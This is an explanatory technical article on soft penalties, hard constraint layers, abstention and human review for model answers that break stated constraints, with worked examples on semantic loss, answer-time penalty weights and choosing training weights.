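# Soft penalties, abstention and human review when a model's answer breaks a stated constraint

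## What are the options when a model's answer breaks a stated constraint?

Most machine-learning models learn from examples that people have labeled with the right answer, such as a photograph with its caption or a sentence with its translation. Training adjusts the model until its own answers come close to these labels. For some tasks, labels cost too much to collect, and for others, nobody knows the right answers. People can then supervise the model more weakly by stating a constraint, which is a rule about which answers are allowed. Examples include a law of physics, a rule of logic, or a suite of tests that a program must pass.

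When an answer breaks a stated constraint, the answer may well be wrong. But the people who wrote the constraint may also have made a mistake or applied it where it does not hold. Whoever builds the system has to decide whether it should forbid such answers, penalize them, withhold or flag them, or pass the case to a human.

### Supervision without correct answers

Stewart and Ermon (2017) give an early and unusually clean demonstration in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*. They filmed a pillow flying across the view of a laptop webcam, collecting 602 images from 65 throws at ten frames a second, to train a neural network to output the pillow's height from a single image. They trained it without any height labels, using the fact that a thrown object's height follows a parabola over time, with a curvature fixed by gravity.

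Each training step runs the network on five consecutive frames to get five heights. The software then fits the closest parabola with gravity's curvature, leaving the starting height and speed free. The loss, the number that training minimizes, adds up the gaps between the five heights and the fitted curve. Stewart and Ermon held back 25 throws and labelled heights by hand only to test the result. On unseen images, the network's outputs had a 90.1% correlation with the pillow's height in pixels. A network trained on labels reached 94.5%, and random outputs would get about 12%.

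The easiest way to satisfy many rules is to give the same answer to every input. Here the gravity term rules that out, because five identical heights form a flat line and no parabola with gravity's curvature is flat. Calculated from the published formula, the loss for any constant answer is about 0.78 on every five-frame sequence. The network also processes each image separately, with no information about the image's place in the sequence, so it cannot produce a memorised curve. It has to use something in the image that rises and falls as the pillow does. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that this is the pillow itself, and Stewart and Ermon called it surprising that the law was enough.

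The constraint alone was not enough in the next experiment, which tracked a man walking at roughly constant speed. A position that never changes also satisfies the constraint, since its speed is always zero, and the network always settled on that answer unless training guarded against it. With an added reward for outputs that vary and a penalty for outputs outside a fixed range, the correlation reached 95.4%, although random noise already averages 45% on this measure.

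Stewart and Ermon acknowledge that writing such rules is a form of supervision and can take a lot of work. But the work does not grow with the number of images. *Learning with Weak Supervision from Physics and Data-Driven Constraints* (Ren, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to object detection and human pose estimation, with few labels or none.

Anyone can mark the height of a pillow, so labels in that experiment were only tedious to collect. More recent work addresses tasks on which people cannot supply good labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a language model label its own training data. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, subject to simple rules of logic. If the task is to compare two responses, for example, "A is better than B" and "B is better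 than A" cannot both be true. The rules also prevent the shortcut from the walking experiment, giving every item the same label, which would make the labels very easy to predict. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks beyond any single expert. It uses complementary labels, in which a person who cannot name the right answer rules out a wrong one.

### What counts as a violation

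*On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives definitions that fit all these cases. A stated constraint is a function C that maps each question x to a set C(x) of admissible answers. This set is never empty, and it may or may not contain the true answer. An answer outside C(x) is a violation.

Many models spread probability over several answers, so a model can violate a constraint to a degree. On a question x, its violation is the total probability it gives to answers outside C(x). Two averages follow:

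- the violation rate V is the model's violation, averaged over all questions;
- the exception rate E is the share of questions whose true answer lies outside C(x). Wang and colleagues call it the noise rate.

In an invented example, a tracker that must obey the law of free fall receives a clip of five frames. It puts the pillow at 1.15, 1.20 and 1.16 metres in the first three. For the last two, it gives probability 0.2 to the pillow continuing to fall, to 1.02 and then 0.78 metres, and 0.8 to the pillow staying at 1.16. The first candidate fits gravity to within a centimetre. Someone has to choose such a tolerance, because rounding alone takes real measurements off an exact parabola. The second candidate does not fit, so the violation on this clip is 0.8. If the tracker's violation averages 0.05 over 99 other clips, V for all hundred is 0.0575. If the pillow actually landed on a shelf in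 two of the hundred, E is 0.02.

Anyone with the model, the constraint and some unlabelled questions can measure V. Measuring E requires true answers, and people usually turn to constraints because they lack them.

### Why an answer breaks a constraint

The simplest explanation for the hanging pillow is that the answer is wrong because the tracker lost the pillow and repeated its last height. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found errors of this sort in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. On a board without pawns or castling rights, rotating or mirroring the position cannot change who is winning, yet it sometimes changed the engine's estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69%. This constraint follows from the rules of chess, so the engine must be at fault, but the violation shows only that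 at least one of the two estimates is wrong, not which one. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that always hold, like this one. They note that looser rules would catch more mistakes, but a human would then have to check what was flagged.

A stated constraint may be false. "People walk at constant speed" is not true in general, but Stewart and Ermon used it on footage where they had observed that it roughly held. Experts also make mistakes in the standards they write. An answer key is a constraint that allows only one answer, and the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, records corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12 more across its tiers.

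A law can also be true but not apply. If the pillow landed on a shelf, the law of gravity would still hold, but the pillow would no longer be in free fall. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) describes a much subtler case. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and an amplitude is the quantity from which physicists calculate how likely a given collision is. Physicists often presumed that, at the lowest order of approximation, the amplitude is zero when exactly one gluon has negative helicity (roughly, a direction of spin) and the rest have positive helicity. The standard argument picks a convenient reference direction, after which a nonzero result would need more factors of momentum than the theory supplies. For certain aligned momenta, that choice means dividing by zero, so the argument fails and the amplitudes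 can be nonzero. These alignments exist in a mathematical spacetime with two time dimensions, or for complex momenta, so they don't occur in ordinary collisions. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the key formula, an internal OpenAI model proved it, and the team checked it by hand. An automatic checker with the rule "these amplitudes are zero" would have marked the correct answer wrong.

Finally, someone may code a correct law wrongly. Stewart and Ermon's paper may contain an example. Its printed equation for free fall gives the gravity term as a(iΔt)², with a = −9.8 m/s², where textbooks have ½a(iΔt)². This may be only a misprint. If the training code had the same error, the constraint would have allowed only curves with twice the real curvature, and the network could have satisfied it by doubling every height. Their test could not have caught this because it measured correlation, which doesn't change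 when every height is doubled.

Depending on the cause, the remedy may be to retrain the model, drop the law, narrow its scope, or fix the code. The violation looks the same in all four cases, with the tracker outputting 1.16 for both of the last two frames.

### Four responses

A hard constraint forbids any answer that breaks it, so the tracker must discard "stayed at 1.16" and report that the pillow kept falling. In the preprint of their paper, Stewart and Ermon (2016) considered restricting a network to valid parabolas, but rejected the idea because it would still need labels and would combine poorly with standard methods against overfitting. A hard constraint makes sense if it is always right, or if exceptions are too rare to matter. If the pillow really is on the shelf, the system rules out the true answer, however confident the model is in it. Wang and colleagues state formally that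 strict enforcement gives the true answer zero probability in every exceptional case.

A soft penalty lowers the score of an answer that breaks the constraint but doesn't rule it out. The tracker starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the shelf, which breaks the constraint. Subtracting 1 from the shelf's score cuts the odds to about 1.5 to 1, so the tracker still reports the shelf. Subtracting 2 makes the fall more likely, so the tracker reports the fall. This approach assumes that the constraint is usually right but may be wrong when the model is confident enough in its answer. The size of the penalty determines how confident the model must be to override the constraint.

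People can also apply the penalty during training, as the free-fall loss did. Song and Lee (2024), in *An Analysis under a Unified Formulation of Learning Algorithms with Output Constraints*, describe the usual training loss, which has one term for accuracy and another for violations. The accuracy term needs labels, but the violation term typically does not. They treat the terms as two separate tasks because an update that helps one can hurt the other. In practice, people can end up adding a strict rule when a penalty isn't enough. Wen and colleagues' scoring function subtracts points for contradictions between labels, but maximising the score still left many contradictions. So they added a repair step, which takes a contradictory pair and picks the best-scoring consistent labels.

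The tracker can abstain and give no heights for the clip, or it can report 1.16 metres and flag the answer as contradicting free fall. Both options suit a designer who trusts neither the model nor the constraint enough to let one overrule the other. Abstention also assumes that a missing answer does less harm than a wrong one. Flagging helps only if somebody reads the flags, but they can be quite informative. For example, a run of flagged clips in which the pillow always stops at 1.16 metres is decent evidence of a shelf.

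Deferral sends the clip to a human reviewer, who watches it and sees where the pillow went. The designer assumes that the reviewer is more likely to be right about this case than the model or the constraint, by enough to justify the reviewer's time, and for pillows that is very likely true.

### When the reviewer knows less than the model

Human review is much less likely to help when the model is superhuman, meaning more accurate at the task than the people who supervise it. Wen and colleagues tested a task of this kind, in which the model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Five human annotators got an estimated 60% right, while the model trained without human labels got 80%. If the two made their errors independently, the model would be right in about 73% of their disagreements, so a reviewer who overruled it would usually replace a right answer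 with a wrong one. The annotators' labels satisfied the logical constraint perfectly despite their lower accuracy, so satisfying a constraint can be weak evidence that an answer is correct.

There is a good argument for relying on constraints when people cannot judge an answer directly. A weak chess player cannot evaluate a difficult position, but knows that rotating the board does not change its value. Fluri and colleagues make this argument for consistency checks, and it seems right for rules of logic and symmetry. It is weaker for empirical laws and rules of thumb. A model that is better at physics than its supervisors is also better able to find cases where a law they trust does not apply, and they will mistake its correct answers in those cases for errors.

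The gluon formula was at least short enough to check by hand. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that an unreleased model had written. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error and revised 14 others. Many of the proofs came in a form that the proof assistant Lean can verify. This is about as strict as a constraint can be, but mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions behind the proofs, which can be hard. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

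The designer therefore has to choose among the four responses without knowing how often the constraint is wrong when the model breaks it, which is the figure that matters most. Experience with the deployed system may not reveal it either. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that without true answers to compare against, failures "could happen silently". If the constraint is wrong and training pushes the model to obey it, V falls, which looks like an improvement to the supervisors.

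## How does a soft penalty differ from forbidding a violation?

A soft penalty applied during training, which Wang and colleagues call regularization with constraints, changes the model but plays no part when the model answers a question. A soft penalty applied at answer time, which they call inference with constraints, leaves the model as it is and changes which answer the system reports. The two methods treat a true exception differently.

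### A penalty during training

In training, the penalty enters through the loss, which has one term for accuracy (the task loss) and one for violations:

training loss = task loss + ρ × violation

The training weight ρ determines how much the task loss must improve to offset a given violation. With ρ = 2, a change that raises the violation by 0.1 still lowers the total loss if it reduces the task loss by more than 0.2. The pillow tracker had no labels, so its loss had no task term to weigh against the gravity constraint. A penalty is soft because other terms in the loss can outweigh it, so training on a constraint alone removes most of the softness.

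Training works by small adjustments, so to use a rule of logic this way, someone has to turn it into a number that changes smoothly with the network's outputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, do this by asking how likely the outputs are to satisfy the rule. Suppose a network gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, and the constraint is that exactly one of them is true. If the labels are independent, the three admissible combinations have these probabilities:

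- only the first is true: 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.252
- only the second is true: 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.162
- only the third is true: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.012

The probabilities of the admissible outcomes add up to 0.426. The remaining 0.574 is the probability of a violation, most of which comes from the first and second labels both being true. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the admissible probability, −ln 0.426 = 0.853.

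Xu and colleagues derived this formula from properties that the loss should have. A stricter rule should never give a lower loss than a looser one, so two ways of writing the same rule give the same loss. An answer that certainly satisfies the rule should have zero loss. If the rule only requires one label to be true, the loss should match the loss for an ordinary label, which is where the logarithm comes from. With a few more conditions, including the independence of the labels, they prove that this is the only formula that qualifies, up to a constant factor that ρ can absorb.

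The logarithm in the semantic loss makes the penalty severe for confident violations. If the violation rises from 0.9 to 0.99, a penalty proportional to it grows by 0.09, but the semantic loss grows by 2.3. This severity helps when the model is confidently wrong, but does harm when the model is confident because it has found a real exception.

The semantic loss also contains no information about which label is correct. In the example, training first lowers all three probabilities, with the second falling fastest. Once the second is a little below one half, training starts to raise the first, and the network ends up confident in the label it rated highest at the start. If that label is wrong, training has reduced the loss while making the network more confident in a wrong answer.

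Other ways of scoring a rule can fail less obviously. Łukasiewicz logic treats truth as a number between 0 and 1, and scores "A or B" as A + B, capped at 1. Pryor, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Using Domain Knowledge to Guide Dialog Structure Induction*, use it for rules such as "the first remark in a dialogue is likely to be a greeting", which help a model learn the structure of dialogues from few labels or none. Suppose a network gives each of three labels a probability of one third. "At least one is true" then counts as fully true, because the thirds add up to 1, and so does "these two are not both true" for every pair. This network therefore gets no penalty, although its semantic loss is 0.81. Xu and colleagues seem to have run into this problem when they tried two versions of the exactly-one rule in this kind of logic. One always came out at 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of it,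 so neither gave the network anything to learn from.

Some rules, such as passing a test suite, are hard to write as a formula. For these, Song and Lee describe a cruder method, which samples the model's answers, checks each one, and rewards those that pass. It needs only a program that can check an answer, but the sampling usually means it takes more computation.

### What training with a penalty achieves

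The exactly-one rule helps most when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with only 100 labelled images, and applying the semantic loss to the unlabelled images raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When every image was labelled, the loss raised accuracy only from 99.34% to 99.36%, because a network that fits the labels already satisfies the rule.

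In one experiment with a harder constraint, a network had to find the shortest path across a four-by-four grid with some edges missing. The constraint required its output to be a path between the right two points. The penalty raised the share of outputs that were valid paths from 7% to 70%, and the share that were entirely correct from 6% to 29%. Accuracy on individual edges fell slightly, from 86% to 83%. Every shortest path is a valid path, so the exception rate E is zero in this task, but 30% of the outputs still broke the rule after training.

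Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test on a wider range of tasks in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*. They had language models translate written rules into logical formulas, then used the formulas to train networks on up to 18 tasks, with ρ set to 1. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both wrong labels and missed ones. When the formula was equivalent to the correct rule, the semantic loss changed F1 by 0 to 0.02 on average, depending on which language model had written the formulas. The penalty probably added so little because the networks also had labels for their training examples.

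Sudoku was the main exception, with gains of 0.11 to 0.15. The size of the gain is uncertain because Sudoku scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 over five runs without the penalty. But the gain is probably real, because F1 rose in all three sets of runs that used a correct formula.

A penalty can make a network obey a rule much more often without making its answers much more accurate. In a sushi-ranking task, the penalty raised the share of outputs that were valid rankings from 6% to at least 88%, but F1 rose only from 0.16 to between 0.18 and 0.25.

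### A penalty at answer time

The standard form of the answer-time penalty comes from *Structured learning with constrained conditional models* (Chang, Ratinov and Roth, 2012). The model scores each candidate answer. The system subtracts the answer-time weight μ from the score of every candidate that breaks the constraint, then reports the candidate with the highest resulting score. Chang and colleagues meant the penalty for answers with many interdependent parts. Training and running a model with those dependencies built in takes a lot of computation, and penalizing the finished scores avoids much of it.

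If the scores are logarithms of probabilities, subtracting μ from a violating answer's score divides its odds by e^μ. A penalty of μ = 1.61, for example, divides the odds by 5. Suppose a question has one violating candidate and one admissible one. If the model gives the violating answer a probability of 70%, the penalty cuts its odds from 7:3 to 7:15, or 32%, and the system reports the admissible answer. If the model starts at 95%, the penalty cuts the odds from 19:1 to 3.8:1, or 79%, and the system still reports the violating answer.

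The two candidates tie when the original odds are 5 to 1, a probability of 5/6, or about 83%. The weight therefore acts as a confidence threshold, and the system breaks the rule only when the model is more than that sure that it should. For any μ, the threshold is 1/(1 + e^−μ). This makes μ easier to reason about than ρ, because a designer can decide directly how sure the model should be before it overrides the rule. Choosing either weight is a separate problem, and the right μ depends on whether the model is right as often as its confidence implies.

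The threshold is exact only with two candidates. Suppose the violating answer has 70% and three admissible answers have 10% each. Dividing the violating answer's probability by 5 gives it a score of 0.14 against 0.10 for each of the others, so it is still chosen. It would have lost to a single admissible answer with 30%. In general, the threshold applies to the violating answer's odds relative to the best admissible answer, so a constraint that allows many answers is easier to override.

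Each constraint can have its own weight, and the penalties add up. If an answer breaks two rules that each divide its odds by 5, its odds fall by a factor of 25 and the threshold rises to 96%. This is reasonable if the rules fail for unrelated reasons. But a designer might state two rules that both come from the law of free fall, one about the pillow's height and one about its speed. A pillow on a shelf breaks both, so the system counts one mistaken assumption twice.

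Raising μ moves the threshold towards certainty. In the two-candidate case, the probability of the violating answer after the penalty is as follows:

| Model's original confidence | Odds divided by 5 | Odds divided by 100 | Infinite weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 32% | 2% | 0% |
| 95% | 79% | 16% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 91% | 0% |

With any finite weight, a model can still report a true exception if it is confident enough. An infinite weight is the same as a hard constraint and rules out the true answer in every exceptional case, so accuracy cannot exceed 1 − E, however good the model is. With two shelf landings in a hundred clips, that ceiling is 98%.

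A training penalty with finite ρ imposes no such ceiling, but the model may have learned not to generate the exception. An answer-time penalty is easier to undo if the rule turns out to be wrong, because the designer can set μ to zero and get the original model back, whereas undoing a training penalty requires retraining.

### Building the constraint into the network

People can also enforce a constraint through the network's architecture. When the answer is a set of labels, the simplest method is a final layer that sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. In the three-label example, the probability of "only the first is true" would rise from 0.252 to 0.252/0.426, or about 0.59. Bortolotti and colleagues tested such a layer alongside the semantic loss.

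When the answer is a set of numbers, the layer can move the output to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (Chen, Constante Flores and Li, 2024) does this for rules such as the conservation of mass in a chemical plant. Suppose 10 kilograms an hour flow into a unit with two outlets, and the network predicts outflows of 7 and 5. The total is 2 too high, so the layer subtracts 1 from each and outputs 6 and 4. For linear equations like this one, a fixed formula gives the exact answer in one step.

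*HardNet* (2024) extends the approach to inequalities. In its worked example, the first output must be at least as large as the second, and the layer changes outputs of 3 and 5 to 4 and 4. The paper also proves that a network with this layer can approximate any function that obeys the constraints, so enforcing them doesn't prevent the network from approximating the true function if that function obeys them. If the true function has exceptions to the constraints, the proof doesn't apply, and the network cannot reproduce those exceptions however much data it is trained on.

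*MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2022) handles rules that offer alternatives, such as "x is at least 2, or at most −2", by giving the network one branch for each alternative. The first branch adds 2 to a non-negative quantity. The second negates such a quantity and subtracts 2. The network learns which branch to use, and both branches satisfy the rule for every input without any tuning. However, if the true value of x is 0, the network cannot output it, however much it is trained.

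For curved constraints, there is often no formula for the nearest admissible point, so *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) corrects the output in steps. At each step, the layer replaces the constraints with straight-line approximations around the current output and moves the output part of the way towards satisfying them. Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step, and so eventually falls below any tolerance the designer picks. The proof requires smooth constraints and small enough steps, and it assumes that the output never reaches a point where it still violates the constraints but no small move reduces the violation.

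In practice the layer runs for a limited number of steps, so some violation remains. Goertzen and colleagues tested it on planning a vehicle's route around an obstacle from 100 starting positions, with 500 correction steps. The worst violation of the equations of motion was 0.058 with the layer and 0.209 for a network trained with a penalty. The worst violation of the obstacle constraint was 0.006 with the layer and 0.045 with the penalty. The layer's plans were also closer to optimal, with an objective value averaging 1.4% above the minimum, against 25% for the penalty.

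That result is more favourable to enforcement than some earlier ones. Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017), in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, found a practical way to impose hard constraints but concluded that it did no better than existing soft penalties. Even when the constraint is correct, the more accurate approach seems to depend on the method and the problem.

Training with such a layer in place minimizes the task loss minus the semantic loss, whereas a training penalty adds the semantic loss. Suppose that "only the first is true" is the right answer in the three-label example. Without the layer, its probability is 0.252 and the task loss is −ln 0.252 = 1.378. With the layer, the probability is 0.592 and the loss is 0.525. The difference, 0.853, is exactly the semantic loss. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The layer removes violations from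 the output whatever the network underneath does, so training no longer discourages the network from producing them. If the layer is later removed, the network may break the rule more often than if it had never had one.

### The case for forbidding, and the reply

The main argument for forbidding violations is that a penalty doesn't guarantee that any particular answer will satisfy the constraint. A training penalty lowers the average violation on the training questions, but the next question may be unlike them. An answer-time penalty applies to every answer, but the model's confidence in an answer can outweigh it. Hoernle and colleagues argue that a penalty in the loss is unsuitable for cases such as a robotic arm that must not move at a dangerous speed. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers connect many models together for chemical plants, so a small error in the mass balance of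 one unit, which may not matter by itself, passes to the next unit and can grow.

Forbidding violations guarantees that the answer obeys the stated rule, which is only useful if the rule is right. It makes good sense for a robotic arm's speed limit, because the limit is a requirement people set rather than a prediction that could turn out to have exceptions. But a constraint such as "this pillow is in free fall" is a claim about the world, and it can be false.

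Most of the experiments that favour enforcement use rules that cannot fail. Chen and colleagues train their networks to imitate a simulator that already conserves mass. The vehicle in Goertzen and colleagues' test follows the same equations that the layer enforces. Hoernle and colleagues "assume that the constraints are correct". These are reasonable choices for testing whether enforcement works, but they do not show how much harm enforcement does when E is above zero.

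A real plant could have a leak, for example. If 10 kilograms an hour go in and only 5 and 4 come out of the two outlets, the mass balance for those outlets is false. A network that has learned the true flows would predict 5 and 4, and the layer would change them to 5.5 and 4.5, which are both wrong.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested a formula, written by a language model, that admitted only 2% of the valid answers to a reasoning task. Used as a penalty, the formula lowered F1 from 0.79, the score of a network without any constraint, to 0.74. Used as a hard layer, it lowered F1 from 0.81, the score of the same layer with the correct formula, to 0.70. The baselines differ and the comparison covers only one formula on one task, but a larger drop with the hard layer is what one would expect, because training on labels can counteract a bad penalty but cannot make the layer output an answer that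 its formula forbids.

In a constrained conditional model, a designer can give the arm's speed limit an infinite weight and an empirical law a finite one. This seems better than treating all constraints the same way, although someone then has to decide which rules are beyond doubt, and people can be wrong about that too.

Enforcement also hides the evidence that a rule is wrong, because an enforced answer never breaks it. Recording what the network predicted before the correction can recover that evidence, but only if the network learned from the real flows before anyone added the layer. At the leaking plant, the layer would then add half a kilogram to each outflow hour after hour, and an engineer might look for the missing kilogram. If training used the corrected outputs instead, an engineer could learn nothing about the leak from the size of the correction, because raw predictions of 5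 and 4 or of 7 and 6 would both become 5.5 and 4.5 and so have the same loss.

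## How should the penalty weight be set?

The right weight depends mainly on how often the constraint is wrong, which designers rarely know. A useful first step is to work out what weight they should choose if they did know, because this also shows how much worse the results get when they guess badly.

### When an answer-time penalty helps

Wang and colleagues prove that an answer-time penalty with some positive weight μ improves a model if and only if V is greater than E, meaning the model breaks the rule more often than the truth does. They measure improvement by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true answer. Cross-entropy is measured in nats, and lower is better. Suppose 2% of pillows land on shelves, breaking the free-fall rule, but a tracker gives rule-breaking answers only 1% probability on average. The tracker already gives those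 answers too little probability, so any penalty makes it worse.

They also give a minimum for the improvement:

gain ≥ V(1 − e^−μ) − μE

The penalty lowers the probability of violating answers, and rescaling then raises all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If the model gives violating answers a total probability of v on a question before the penalty, rescaling adds at least v(1 − e^−μ) to the log-probability of every answer. Averaged over questions, this gain is at least V(1 − e^−μ), where V is the average of v. On an exception, where the true answer violates the constraint, the penalty also subtracts μ from that answer's log-probability. If exceptions make up a share E of questions, this subtraction lowers the average log-probability of the true answer by μE.

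As μ rises, the benefit grows at a rate of Ve^−μ and the cost at a rate of E. The bound is highest when the two rates are equal, at μ = ln(V/E), which divides the odds of a violating answer by V/E. Wang and colleagues don't state this as a rule for choosing μ, but it follows from their bound.

With V = 10% and E = 2%, the best weight on this basis is ln 5, or 1.61. The guaranteed gain is 0.10 × 0.8 − 1.61 × 0.02 = 0.048 nats, which is like multiplying the probability of the true answer by 1.05 on every question. The guarantee ends near μ = 4.97, where the bound falls to zero. The figures change quickly with E, as this table for V = 10% shows:

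| Exception rate E | Weight that maximises the bound | Guaranteed gain (nats) | Guarantee ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.00 | 0.080 | 20.0 |
| 2% | 1.61 | 0.048 | 4.97 |
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.015 | 1.59 |
| 8% | 0.22 | 0.002 | 0.46 |
| 10% or more | 0 | 0 | no penalty helps |

Overestimating E is safer than underestimating it, because too small a weight can only lose some of the possible gain, while the harm from too large a weight has no limit. A designer who thinks E is 2% when it is really 0.5% still gets a guaranteed gain of 0.072, most of what was available. But if the designer assumes 0.5% and sets μ to 3 when E is really 5%, the penalty raises the cross-entropy by 0.050 nats for a model whose violation is 10% on every question.

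The bound is cautious, and the paper's appendix gives a more exact result. As μ rises, the gain changes at a rate equal to the penalized model's violation rate minus E. The best weight is therefore the one at which the penalized model breaks the rule as often as the true answers do. A designer who knows E can find this weight by raising μ until the measured violation rate falls to E, which requires no labels beyond any used to find E.

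The exact best weight is never below ln(V/E), and it can be much higher. If the 10% violation is spread evenly over all questions, the best weight is 1.69, close to the bound of 1.61. V is also 10% if the model puts 90% on violating answers in one ninth of the questions and none elsewhere. If all the exceptions fall in that ninth, the rule fails there 18% of the time, so the model's 90% is far too high and the best weight is 3.71.

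Cross-entropy can also improve while the number of right answers falls. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and on 90 of them it is right and obeys the rule. On another eight, it gives 90% probability to a wrong answer that breaks the rule, 9% to a wrong answer that obeys it, and 1% to the true answer, which also obeys it. The last two are real exceptions, where the true answer breaks the rule. On these, the model gives 90% to the true answer and 10% to a wrong answer that obeys the rule. V is 9% and E is 2%, so the theorem applies, and the best weight is 3.58. At this weight, the true answer's probability rises from 1% to 8% on the eight questions, and cross-entropy improves by an average of 0.136 nats over all 100. The system still gets all eight wrong, because the wrong answer that obeys the rule is now the most probable. It also gets the two exceptions wrong, so it answers 90 questions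 correctly instead of 92.

Wang and colleagues have a separate result for a measure closer to accuracy, the average probability of the true answer. Each violation counts in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the true answer on that question, so a penalty barely improves this measure when that probability is close to zero. They can give only a sufficient condition for a penalty to help, and the weights that help may not form a single range. The condition V > E is therefore a good test of whether a penalty will improve the model's probabilities, but a weaker test of whether the system will be right more often.

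### The training weight

For the training weight ρ, Wang and colleagues give a limit on the damage. They compare the model trained with the penalty to the most accurate model available, using the average probability that a model fails to give to the true answer. The penalty can raise this error by at most

ρ × (V of the most accurate model − lowest possible V)

If the most accurate model has a violation rate of 3% and some other model never breaks the rule, training with ρ = 1 lowers accuracy by at most three percentage points, and training with ρ = 0.1 by at most 0.3. If the most accurate model already has the lowest possible violation rate, the penalty doesn't lower accuracy.

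This damage can occur even when the constraint is always true. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to the true answer, 10% to a wrong answer that satisfies the constraint, and 30% to answers that break it. With ρ = 1, its loss is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. A second model gives 31% to the true answer and 69% to that same wrong answer, for a loss of 0.69. Minimizing the loss therefore selects the second model, although it gives the true answer only about half as much probability.

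A penalty is still useful when labels are scarce, because it rules out many models that would fit the few labels by chance. Wang and colleagues show that the trained model's violation rate is at most 1/ρ above the lowest possible, so a larger ρ leaves fewer models to choose between. With plenty of labels, this benefit shrinks but the bias remains. In the digit experiment described earlier, the penalty likewise helped far more when labels were scarce. So ρ should generally fall as the number of labels grows.

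The two weights also interact. If ρ is at least 1/(E − lowest possible V), no answer-time penalty can lower the trained model's cross-entropy, because training has already pushed the violation rate down to E or below. With E = 2% and a lowest possible V of zero, the proof guarantees this once ρ reaches 50, but a much smaller ρ may have the same effect. A designer should therefore measure V again before adding an answer-time penalty to a model trained with a penalty.

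### Finding a weight by search

People usually choose the penalty weight ρ by training with several values and keeping the one that works best. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that this is the wrong approach when a model has to meet a fixed requirement. The weight sets how much accuracy to trade for a given reduction in violation, but people usually care about how much violation results, and they can't tell that from the weight in advance. For some problems, no fixed weight gives the right result.

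Their example is to minimise cos x, for x between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. Cosine falls as x grows, so the answer is the largest x allowed, which is 30°, where cos x is 0.866. The penalized version minimises cos x + c sin x, for some fixed weight c. The graph of this sum is an arch, so its minimum is always at one of the ends. The sum is 1 at 0° and c at 90°. If c is less than 1, the minimum is at 90°, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is more than 1, the minimum is at 0°, where sin x is within the limit but cos x is 1, higher than the 0.866 at 30°. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives 30°.

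The example depends on penalizing all of sin x, including the part that the limit allows. If the penalty applies only to the excess over 0.5, then with a weight of 2 the total is 0.866 at 30° and 1 at 90°, and the minimum is at 30°. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. The difference matters for a rule with exceptions, because a penalty of ρV keeps pushing V down after it has reached E, while a penalty on the excess of V over E would stop there.

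Their second example shows more clearly how much training the search requires. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits using at most half of its connections, a constraint on the network's size rather than its answers. A penalty weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of connections active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They then narrowed the range by repeatedly trying its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The next five runs gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, which was within their tolerance of one percentage point. The search took seven full training runs to meet one target, and they say a constrained method needs only one.

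Ramirez and colleagues also say that overshooting the target hurt performance in this example, but all seven networks had training accuracy of at least 99.96%, including the one with only a quarter of its connections. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a poor weight reduces accuracy, though it is good evidence that searching for a suitable weight is slow.

Search also needs a way to tell which weight worked best, which can be hard when people rely on constraints because they have no labels. The designer can measure whether a model meets a required level of sparsity, but the natural test for an uncertain law is accuracy on labelled questions. Choosing the weight with the lowest V instead would always favour the heaviest penalty.

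### Letting training adjust the weight

The alternative that Ramirez and colleagues illustrate is Lagrangian dual ascent, in which the designer states the constraint level and the software adjusts ρ during training. For a rule that an answer can break, it works like this:

1. Set ρ to zero and choose a constraint level, such as V ≤ 2%.
2. Measure the model's current violation rate and subtract the level from it.
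3. Multiply the difference by a step size and add the result to ρ. If ρ would become negative, set it to zero.
4. Take an ordinary training step on the task loss plus ρ times the violation.
5. Go back to step 2.

With a step size of 5 and a violation rate of 10%, the first update raises ρ by 5 × 0.08 = 0.4. If the rate has fallen to 8% by the next update, ρ rises by another 0.3. ρ keeps rising while the violation rate is above 2%, which puts more and more emphasis on obeying the rule during training. If the rate drops to 1%, ρ falls by 0.05 and accuracy counts for slightly more again. At exactly 2%, ρ doesn't change. A fixed penalty is the special case with a step size of zero.

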